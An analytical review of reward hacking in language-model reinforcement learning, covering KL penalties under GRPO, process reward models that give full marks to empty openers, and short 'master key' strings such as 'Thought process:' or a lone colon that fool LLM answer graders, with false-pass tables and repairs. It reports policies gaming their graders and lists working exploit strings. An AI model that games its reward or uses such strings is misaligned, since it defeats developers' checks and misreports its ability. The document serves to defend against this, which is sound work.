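Scoring the published strings with a reference model would settle which row is closest.

Under a KL penalty, gibberish is a much less efficient way for a policy to raise its score than writing better answers, even in the last row. If the scores of ordinary replies to a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, best-of-16 sampling gains about 3.5 points for 1.8 nats of KL divergence, or 1.9 points per nat. The random-permutation string gains 0.0013 points per nat in the first row and 0.013 in the last.

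Kwa and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty can't help at all if the scores of the reference model's replies have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by very occasionally producing replies with extreme scores, while the true quality of its replies stays about the same.

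The scores they sampled from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, so they had to add an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to produce the failure. They then trained a small policy with PPO and a KL penalty that adjusted itself to hold the divergence near a target. The policy ended up repeating "the" and earning rewards above a billion. TOMPA's strings are not evidence of a heavy tail, because their high scores come with an enormous KL divergence.

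### The penalty that GRPO applies

The break-even calculation describes the ideal policy for the usual objective, but a real GRPO run differs from that ideal in two ways that have opposite effects.

GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of an extreme score. If one reply in a group of eight is gibberish that scores 26.3 points above seven equal answers, the standard deviation is 8.7, and the gap shrinks to 3.0. A raw gap of 1,000 points would also shrink to 3.0. At 10 nats per token, a gap of 3.0 outweighs the KL penalty only if β is below 0.00015, so in this respect the penalty blocks the string more easily than it would with raw scores.

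The other difference weakens the penalty, possibly by a lot. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss, as Lambert explains. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that this placement changes what the policy learns. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. GRPO adds

β · (ρ − 1 − log ρ)

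to the loss for each token the policy samples. This is a sound estimate of the KL divergence, but training depends on its gradient, and the gradient is biased. Differentiating the formula shows that it pushes against a sampled token with a strength of β(1 − ρ). However improbable the reference model finds the token, that strength never exceeds β.

With β = 0.04, a gibberish reply with an advantage of 2.65 would still get a net push of about 2.61 per token. If the developer subtracted the full penalty from the reward instead, the same reply would lose 0.04 × 20,480 = 819 points, far more than the 26.3 it gained.

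GRPO's version pulls the policy back when it samples an ordinary token whose probability has fallen, since ρ is then above 1. But a policy that has converged on gibberish seldom samples such tokens, so a coefficient well above 0.0013 doesn't guarantee that GRPO would block the string.

Shah and colleagues trained policies on mathematics problems with several versions of the penalty. Training was stable with GRPO's version, but versions with an unbiased gradient gave better results on mathematics and other subjects. An exact checker supplied the reward in those runs, so they don't show how well each version works when a reward model makes errors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that makes the gradient unbiased, which should restore most of the penalty's missing strength.

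### Training with little or no penalty

Developers use widely varying penalties. DeepSeekMath set β to 0.04, about 30 times the break-even value for the full objective. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used GRPO with a learned reward model, set it to 0.002. On the scale of the Llama-based reward model, a β of 0.002 would block the random-permutation string at 10 nats per token but not at 3.

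Some developers drop the penalty. The DeepSeek-V3.2 paper reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. When an exact checker supplies the reward, gibberish gets no reward, so dropping the penalty doesn't expose the policy to this attack. The risk is greater if a developer uses the same settings for chat or creative writing, where a learned model supplies the reward. Even for reasoning tasks, *SAGE* (2026) notes that weakening the penalty often destabilizes training and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy.

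A penalty can also weaken during a run if the reference model is replaced from time to time with the latest policy, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if the policy reaches the ideal solution in each round, k rounds with the same penalty coefficient β end at the same policy as a single round with β/k. With β = 0.04, the effective coefficient after 32 rounds would be 0.00125.

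In that paper's experiments, resetting the reference gave a much higher true reward than lowering β, although both had similar effects on the reward model's score. The formula therefore shows what resets could permit, which may never happen in an actual run.

Without a penalty, the main protection against TOMPA's strings is that a policy is unlikely to find them by chance. Nobody knows how well this protection holds in long runs, or in runs that encourage a policy to explore. A developer could test it by repeating the TOMPA experiment without the mapping, once with β = 0 and once with an ordinary penalty. Starting a policy from a mixture of good answers and gibberish would also help, because intermediate strings might provide a path from one to the other. Adv-RM's attacker, which had no mapping, did learn to hide gibberish in the middle of long replies.

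The KL penalty grows with every improbable token, so it is much less effective against short exploits. In the search by Christian and colleagues, adding an unclosed bold mark and a full stop to the word "LIFE" raised its score by at least 5.5 points. Even if those two tokens added 10 nats each to the KL term, they would still increase the penalized reward at any β below about 0.28.

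## Token search and reinforcement learning against graders of reasoning steps

A string search can show that a reward model has errors, but only a training run can show which of them a policy will find. *Reward Under Attack*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tried both methods on the same process reward models, which score each step of reasoning rather than only the whole reply. The string search failed completely against one of these models, yet within 100 steps of policy training, that model gave a perfect score to a reply that contained no mathematics.

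The researchers tested three public graders of mathematical reasoning. Two come from the company Skywork and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. On the usual benchmark, the Qwen model is much the best. ProcessBench asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or to recognize that there is none. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report a score of 73.5 for the Qwen model, which they built, and 42.1 and 36.4 for the larger and smaller Skywork models. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.)

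### From step scores to one score

These graders give each step a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually train them on individual steps labelled right or wrong, so a score estimates the probability that the step is right. The scores have no arbitrary constant for each prompt, so they can be compared directly across problems.

A developer needs a rule for combining the step scores into one reward for the whole solution. *Reward Under Attack* uses the last step's score for the Skywork models and the lowest step score for Qwen. If four steps score 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, the first rule gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.2.

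The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores estimate. Some developers have a language model complete each partial solution several times, and label its last step by how often the completions reach the right answer. A grader trained on these labels estimates the chance of eventual success, so its last score already accounts for the whole solution. Others have people or a language model judge whether each step is correct. The lowest score or the product of all the scores suits graders trained this way, because one wrong step spoils the solution. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used graders to pick the best of eight solutions, the last score worked better for the first kind of grader, and the lowest score or the product for the second. They trained the Qwen model on both kinds of label, keeping only solutions where the two agreed on the location of the error.

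According to its model card, Skywork ranked solutions by the average score over all steps (0.65 in the example) rather than using either rule. Averaging would have made the string search much harder.

### Changes that keep or break the meaning

The first test uses PRM-BiasBench, a set of ProcessBench solutions altered in eight ways. An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack*, from 2025, introduced it. Four of the alterations should not change the score, and the other four should lower it. GPT-4o checked the alterations, and the researchers inspected those that moved a score by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score.

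| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Meaning kept* | | |
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steps made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Steps made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Clauses reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Meaning broken* | | |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
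| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's text doesn't match this table. According to its conclusion, Qwen misses mismatches between question and solution, while Skywork does the opposite. But changed numbers are a mismatch of that kind, and they lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 points, its largest drop. According to a figure caption, Qwen also misses unfounded assumptions, but the table shows a drop of 0.78 for those. If the table is right, Qwen is the stricter grader on three of the four meaning-breaking changes. The rule for combining step scores may explain part of the gap, since one bad step can pull down the lowest score without affecting the last one.

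The researchers' conclusion that current graders detect fluency rather than check reasoning is too strong for a model that takes off 0.85 points when the numbers are wrong. A small drop in score also isn't always a fault. A solution can be sound without its question attached, so it isn't clear how far the score should fall in the last row.

But the averages hide failures. For unfounded assumptions, Qwen's losses had a standard deviation of 0.35. If each solution either kept its score or lost one fixed amount, that spread would mean about one in six kept its score. Skywork had an average loss of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which would mean four in five did.

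Qwen also does worse on PRMBench, a benchmark with a different collection of errors. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that it accepted 95 percent of the correct steps but caught only 31 percent of the wrong ones. They blame training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset labelled by people, 73 percent of steps are correct, although only 14 percent of solutions are.

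The stability under rewording has limits too. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, added redundant steps that restate or recheck earlier ones. This raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6 percent of solutions. Their analysis covers graders whose solution score is the average over steps. If m added steps score r_new on average, and the k original steps score r_old, the score changes by

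m/(k + m) · (r_new − r_old).

Adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.7. Under the lowest-score rule, an added step can't raise the score by itself, so padding is less of a threat. Low-scoring solutions can also pass the threshold easily, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, and the researchers had deliberately corrupted half of the solutions.

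### Searching with blended tokens

The second test adds up to 100 tokens to a solution and searches for the ones that raise its score most. Gradients predict the effect of token swaps poorly, so the search treats each position as a mixture of tokens, a method that Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, had developed for text classifiers:

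1. Give every position an adjustable number θ_j for each token j in the vocabulary.
2. Turn these numbers into probabilities, π_j ∝ e^((θ_j + g_j)/T), where g_j is random noise and T sets how evenly the probability spreads.
3. Feed the grader a blend of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model: e(π) = Σ π_j · e(j).
4. Compute how the score would change with every θ_j, and adjust them all together.

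Unlike Greedy Coordinate Gradient, this search can change all positions at once. However, it uses a blend of tokens at each position, such as 60 percent "so" and 40 percent "7", which isn't text and may score well even when no real token does. Guo and colleagues therefore draw several real strings from the finished mixture and test each one.

*Reward Under Attack* also penalizes the entropy of each mixture, −Σ π_j log π_j. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. The weight of this penalty rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 rounds of adjustment, so the search can explore mixtures at first but is pushed to settle on real tokens near the end.

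The researchers optimized each string on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, then added it to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 exam. They placed the string after the solution for the Skywork models and between the question and the solution for Qwen.

| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B, 2024 | Skywork 1.5B, 2025 | Skywork 7B, 2024 | Skywork 7B, 2025 | Qwen 7B, 2024 | Qwen 7B, 2025 |
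|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 | 0.287 | 0.320 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 | 0.352 | 0.389 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

On Skywork 1.5B, one string of 100 tokens raised the score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to problems it had not been fitted to. The sample is very small, and chance could easily explain the changes of a few hundredths for the other two models, but not a rise this large.

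The last-step rule made the search easier because the string sits where the grader produces the only score that counts. If a solution has ten steps that all score 0.305 and the string raises the last one to 0.924, the overall score under Skywork's own averaging rule would rise only to 0.367. An attacker could raise the average further by adding many high-scoring steps, but this would require a longer string.

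On the 2024 problems, the search was supposed to raise Qwen's score, but with 100 tokens it ended at 0.437, well below the 0.658 of the untouched solutions. The researchers suggest that raising one step's score pushes others down, so the lowest never rises. The optimizer may also have been poor at this objective, or nearly any junk before a solution may lower the score by more than the search could recover. Because the search did worse than leaving the solutions unchanged, its failure is weak evidence that Qwen is robust.

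They also measured how much of the region around each string keeps a high score, on the theory that a wide peak is easier to exploit. At 100 tokens, this volume was 1.50 for Skywork 1.5B, compared with 0.69 around random strings. But Qwen had the largest volume, 1.57, and its strings didn't work, so the measure evidently doesn't predict whether an attack succeeds.

### Training a policy on the step scores

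For the third test, the researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chatbot, on the 2024 AIME problems, with the grader's score as the reward. They did one run with Skywork 1.5B as the grader and another with Qwen 7B, and tracked how many answers were actually right.

With Skywork, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4 percent, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

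That sentence contains no errors, so the lowest step score is perfect. Attempting any actual mathematics would put that score at risk. If a weak policy gets each step right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, only 11 percent of its ten-step solutions will be free of errors.

### How much of the Skywork gain was style

To find out what the Skywork grader had been rewarding, the researchers took the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems and had them reworded with the mathematics unchanged. The average scores were:

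| Solutions | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |

Training added 0.395 points (0.641 − 0.246), and rewording removed 0.169 of them (0.641 − 0.472), or 43 percent. The paper attributes this share to style and the remaining 57 percent to content. "Content" here covers whatever survives rewording. It can't mean correct mathematics, given the policy's accuracy, but it may include the length of the solution and the order of its steps. Length and order might just as well count as style, in which case 43 percent is too low.

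The figure could also be too high, because rewording may itself lower scores. In the first test, it lowered them by 0.02 points on average. If it did the same here regardless of training, style's share would drop to 38 percent. The researchers could have checked this by also rewording the untrained policy's solutions. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues use would be another way to remove the rewriter's influence.

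In the first test, rewording ordinary solutions changed a Skywork grader's score by 0.02 points, while rewording solutions from a policy trained against a Skywork grader changed the score by 0.17. The graders differed in size, which may explain part of the difference. But training also rewards a policy for using the few phrasings that do affect the score.

### Why the search missed what training found

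Judged by the string search alone, a developer would have chosen Qwen 7B over Skywork 1.5B. In training, Qwen failed faster and more completely.

The search could only add text to the existing solution. Under the lowest-score rule, a step that scores 0.2 keeps the total at 0.2 or below unless the added text changes how the grader scores that step. The reinforcement learning policy could leave the bad step out. A search that could replace the whole solution, like the single-token search by Christian and colleagues, would probably have found high-scoring empty replies quickly.

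An empty reply is also much easier for a policy to reach than a string of odd tokens. Suppose the starting model writes only that opening sentence once in 10,000 tries. A policy that always writes it then has a KL divergence of log 10,000 = 9.2 nats from the starting model. If the sentence raises the score by 0.8, always writing it increases the training objective when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is below 0.8 / 9.2, or about 0.09. The 100-token string for Skywork 1.5B raised the score by 0.62. At 10 nats per token, always writing it would produce a divergence of 1,000 nats, so it would increase the objective only when β is below about 0.0006. Many developers use a β between those two values, where the penalty would outweigh the gain from the string but not the gain from the empty reply.

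Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, had already found the same failure with their own grader. Their policies ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. They explain that such a grader processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. It can therefore score a polite opening as a good first step even when the response ends there.

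A developer can easily test for this failure before training by scoring a blank reply, a greeting and an opening sentence on a few hundred problems, combining the step scores by the same rule as in the training run. If these replies score higher than real solutions, the policy will very likely learn to produce them.

### Problems the policy could hardly solve

Accuracy in *Reward Under Attack* was below 4 percent after training, but this doesn't show that training destroyed an ability the policy once had. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured 12.0 percent on the 2024 AIME for a Qwen model that is the same size as the policy but specializes in mathematics, and 12.3 percent for a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The policy is a small general model, so it presumably started much lower.

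Hard problems also make any grader look worse. At 3 percent accuracy, 78 percent of groups of eight solutions contain no correct one. GRPO then compares wrong solutions with each other, and whatever the grader happens to prefer among them is what the policy learns. Agrawal and colleagues derive a related limit for best-of-n. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, and let a pass-or-fail grader accept every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones. As n grows, the chance that the selected solution is correct approaches

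p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With α = 0.1, the limit is 97 percent on problems the policy solves three-quarters of the time and 24 percent on problems it solves 3 percent of the time. Rejecting correct solutions only slows progress toward the limit, so they argue that developers should worry more about wrong steps that pass.

*Reward Under Attack* has no run with an exact checker as the reward, which would have shown how much the policy could have learned from these problems. *Stop Summation* includes such a run, on about 8,000 easier problems. Cheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with step scores alone and the lowest-score rule. Its average on five benchmarks rose from 33.5 to 40.3, almost the same as the 40.6 it reached with an exact checker. On the 2024 AIME, however, its accuracy stayed at 13.3 percent with step scores and fell to 10.0 percent with the checker.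 So one would expect flat AIME accuracy in a model this small even with a perfect reward.

The easier problems did not prevent the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at about step 270, after real gains, and every run that relied on step scores alone eventually collapsed too. The benchmark results come from the best checkpoint of each run, and picking that checkpoint requires knowing the answers. The difficulty of AIME may explain why the policies in *Reward Under Attack* learned so little mathematics before finding the exploit, but it doesn't explain why they found it.

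The rule for combining step scores also affected how soon training collapsed. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded the sum of future step scores instead of the lowest one, the collapse came by training step 25. Steps that only planned the solution scored higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

### Restoring a check on the outcome

*Reward Under Attack* recommends adversarial training on altered solutions such as those in PRM-BiasBench, along with some check on the final answer. Adversarial training seems unlikely to stop replies that contain only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The generator in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, for instance, looks only for incorrect steps that the grader accepts. The opening is a bad reply only because nothing follows it. It is not an incorrect step, so a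 grader that accepts it has made no mistake by that standard.

Checking answers addresses this directly, even if the check covers only some problems. Cheng and colleagues used step scores for all 8,000 of their problems and supplied known answers for 800. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model then trained stably and averaged 53.3, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for the checker alone. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with a general 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at step 365, as the policy filled its replies with repetition that neither the checker nor the grader penalized.

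Another option is to phase out the step scores. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with one reward for good intermediate steps and another for the result. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the result reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final edit, which resembles the empty opening but with more activity. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept its early benefit and reduced the hacking.

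Cheng and colleagues also hoped that generative graders, which write out a judgment in words, would detect a missing solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies against such graders and found a different flaw. After attempting the assigned problem, the policies appended another problem that was already solved, and the graders gave the whole reply full marks. Two of the graders awarded the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps. The researchers then required exactly one final answer with nothing after it. When they also made the average step score 40 percent of the reward, the policies wrote more and more reasoning steps as training went on.

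## Short strings that fool model-based graders of answers

When a question has a known answer, a language model can act as a generative reward model that grades replies. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's reply, then outputs YES (a reward of 1) if the two answers match and NO (a reward of 0) otherwise. Developers use such graders because fixed rules reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". On mathematics, rule-based checkers reject about 7 to 14 percent of correct answers, according to work reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that many model-based graders pass a reply that consists of a single colon.

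A YES or NO verdict has no margin and no arbitrary constant for each prompt. The tester measures false passes, where the grader answers YES to a reply that doesn't contain the right answer. A reply that is only a colon should always get a NO, so the tester needs neither a neutral baseline nor human annotators. The false-pass rate is the share of questions on which the grader passes the string.

Leaving aside the KL penalty, a policy gains by always writing a string if the string's false-pass rate is higher than the share of questions the policy passes by trying to solve them. A false-pass rate of 10 percent is therefore much more dangerous on problems that the policy solves 3 percent of the time than on problems it usually gets right.

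### A collapsed run and a list of ten strings

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader. The smaller model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. After training, it answered 94.26 percent of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader passed about 90 percent of the replies.

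A policy trained against a process reward model collapsed to almost the same sentence, but that kind of model grades individual steps, and an opening sentence can be a correct first step. In this run, the grader was supposed to look for a final answer, and the reply contained none. The KL penalty (β = 0.01) was far too weak to block such a short reply.

The researchers tested ten replies of this kind, which they call "master keys". Six are reasoning openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". The other four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. They submitted each one as the complete reply to about 18,000 questions from five datasets. The standard grading prompt told the model to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

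The table shows the average false-pass rate over the ten strings, in percent, and the highest rate for any one string. The last three graders are models that developers trained specifically to check answers.

| Grader | Mixed subjects | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (harder) | AIME (hardest) | Highest for one string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 (blank, AIME) |
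| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 (blank, AIME) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 ("Solution", AIME) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 ("Solution", MATH) |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 ("Let's solve...", GSM8K) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 (blank, MATH) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 ("Let's solve...", GSM8K) |
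| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 ("Thought process:", mixed) |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 ("Thought process:", AIME) |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 (blank, NaturalReasoning) |

These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern is more useful. A policy needs only one string that works, so the last column matters more than the averages. On AIME, six of the ten strings almost never fooled General-Verifier, but "Thought process:" fooled it on 87 percent of the questions.

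High accuracy on normal replies does not mean that a grader will resist these strings. On VerifyBench, which tests graders on normal replies, Qwen2.5 72B was right 94.3 percent of the time and GPT-4o 94.2 percent. Averaged over all strings and datasets, however, Qwen passed 66.8 percent of the empty replies and GPT-4o 14.6 percent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where model-based graders were more accurate than rules in static tests but easier to exploit. It recommends discriminative graders, which classify a reply without generating text, because they were much harder to fool than generative ones.

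### Graders that solve the question themselves

Larger graders were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest false-pass rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The false-pass rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

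Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Their tests of written reasoning offer some support. They let graders reason before the verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the false-pass rate rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K, which it can mostly solve, and from 22.1 to 51.6 percent on MATH. On AIME, where it can solve very little, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.2 percent.

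This can't be the whole explanation. When Llama 3 8B gave one-word verdicts, it passed 82 percent of the strings on AIME, and it surely couldn't solve most of those problems, especially without writing anything down. When it reasoned in writing, the rate dropped to about 8 percent. Perhaps a grader given an empty solution followed by a reference answer sometimes just judges whether the reference is a plausible answer to the question.

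Removing the question from the prompt should help in either case, and it did. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on NaturalReasoning. The researchers recommend leaving the question out for mathematics but warn that in other subjects a grader often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

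### Finding more strings by similarity

To see whether the ten strings were special, Zhao and colleagues collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words from sources such as Wikipedia and worked solutions to math problems. They used a small language model to convert each one into a vector, then found the five whose vectors were closest to that of each of the three English openers. They picked two of each five at random and tried them on GPT-4o.

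All six strings worked to some extent. "Let's do this step by step." passed on 50 percent of GSM8K questions, "Solution:" on 36.6 percent and "The solution" on 7.6 percent. On every dataset, the six had a slightly higher average pass rate than the original ten. A filter that blocked only the ten known strings would therefore provide very little protection.

### Training on truncated answers

The repair adds examples of unfinished answers to a grader's training data. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded replies, which an earlier team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They drew 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical one states only that the mode, median and average must be found. They labelled all of these NO and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined data. None of the ten test strings was in the training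 set.

Multi-sub RM provides a fair comparison, because it has the same base model and the same data without the truncated answers:

| | Qwen2.5 7B, untrained as a grader | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM 7B (with truncated answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false-pass rate (%) | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Highest false-pass rate (%) | 31.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o (kappa) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
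| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| VerifyBench accuracy (%) | 89.1 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| VerifyBench-Hard accuracy (%) | 80.2 | 82.5 | 84.4 |

The truncated answers removed most of the remaining false passes with almost no loss of agreement, but ordinary grading data had already lowered the average false-pass rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. Oddly, the verdicts in those data came from Qwen2.5 72B, the grader that had failed in the collapsed run. It judges real attempts well, and the model trained on its verdicts evidently did not learn its tendency to pass empty ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of the repaired grader did slightly worse than the smaller one, with an average false-pass rate of 0.8 percent and a maximum of 5.4 percent.

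The study began with a failed training run but didn't repeat that run with the repaired grader. Gupta and Joshi note that the repair has been tested only on fixed replies.

### New strings against the repaired grader

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searches for new strings without starting from known ones. The method prompts a language model with a question and the heading that normally precedes a solution, then collects likely continuations of up to seven tokens. It inserts each continuation into the full grading prompt as the reply and keeps those that change the grader's verdict from NO to YES.

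These strings are much easier for a policy to reach than those from a gradient-guided search. Their perplexities were between 1 and 100, or at most 4.6 nats per token, which is about 32 nats for seven tokens. Gradient-guided strings in the same comparison had perplexities above a million, or at least 13.8 nats per token.

Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose models and tested the resulting strings on specialized graders, including Multi-sub RM and Master-RM 7B. In this table, a question counts as a false pass if any string in the set fools the grader, so the rates are higher than averages over single strings.

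| False passes (%) | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original ten strings* | | | | |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| *New strings* | | | | |
| Multi-sub RM | 2.25 | 10.77 | 9.18 | 2.48 |
| Master-RM 7B | 2.25 | 9.63 | 8.86 | 2.33 |

I think this comparison is the most informative one, though the paper doesn't draw attention to it. Training on the truncated answers nearly eliminated false passes on the original strings but made hardly any difference on the new ones. Both graders are still far more robust than the general-purpose models, which the new strings usually fooled on over 90 percent of questions, but most of that robustness seems to come from the ordinary grading data.

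Some of the remaining passes may be correct, since a string that contains the digit 3 can match a reference answer of 3. Li and colleagues excluded such matches in other tests but don't mention doing so in this one. In a test that did exclude them, they appended the strings to wrong answers instead of submitting the strings alone, and neither grader passed any of those answers. However, they never ran the full search on Master-RM, which might have found strings better at fooling it.

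They also trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, this time with Qwen3 30B as the grader. In five of ten runs, the grader gave at least 200 false passes, the researchers' threshold for a collapse. They repaired this grader differently, by fine-tuning it to reject the strings they had found, both alone and inside plausible solutions, along with ordinary wrong answers. None of ten new runs collapsed, and the average number of false passes fell from 655 to 42 out of 8,000 replies. On GSM8K, three runs collapsed before the repair and none did after.

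Before the repair, empty replies made up 88 percent of the false passes across both datasets. The repair also cut their number from 11,594 to 74.

Such tests can miss a grader's weaknesses, as General-Verifier shows. In Li and colleagues' static test, it had almost no false passes on either set of strings, yet all five training runs that used it as the grader collapsed. While checking an unfinished solution, it would make up an answer in its reasoning and then approve it. Zhao and colleagues had measured an 87 percent false-pass rate for the same grader on AIME. A likely reason for the conflict is that Li and colleagues' static test read the verdict from the first tokens of the output, whereas General-Verifier reasons before it decides, so a test should run the grader exactly as training will.

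### Failed runs as regression tests

Replies from a collapsed run can serve as regression tests for new graders, like the tests programmers keep to check that a fixed bug has not returned. The run has already done a compute-intensive search, and because a policy produced these replies during training, they are known to be reachable. If the replies contain no answer, the correct verdict is known, and a developer can try them on every new grader in minutes.

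*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its grader as a reward in training. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which made the language model inside the grader approve them. Adding a style check stopped this. *Gaia2* also tests the grader on known correct sequences of actions, altered in ways that should either keep or change the verdict.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a fixed audit set with four kinds of bad replies: those with no final answer, irrelevant ones, plausible but wrong ones, and adversarial ones. Removing a rule-based check from the grader left its accuracy on regular replies about the same but raised its false-pass rate on replies with no final answer from 11.5 to 15.1 percent, a change that a test with only regular replies would have missed.

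A collapsed run searches narrowly because a policy that has found one working string gains little by trying others. This is why a single phrase made up 94 percent of the replies in Zhao and colleagues' run. The researchers had to add the blank space themselves, and it was the most effective string against Claude 4 Sonnet and both Llama models. It therefore helps to add variants of whatever a run finds. Some variants should stay out of the grader's training data, or a good result may only show that the grader has memorized the list. The test also needs short correct answers that should pass, because a grader that rejected everything would have no false passes.

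An experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) suggests how low the false-pass rate must be. It used an exact checker with a planted error that passed any reply containing the word "python". Policies collapsed when the trigger always worked, but they didn't exploit it when it worked at random half the time. This fits the comparison of f with p, since a policy that can solve most of its problems loses reward by relying on a trigger that fails half the time.

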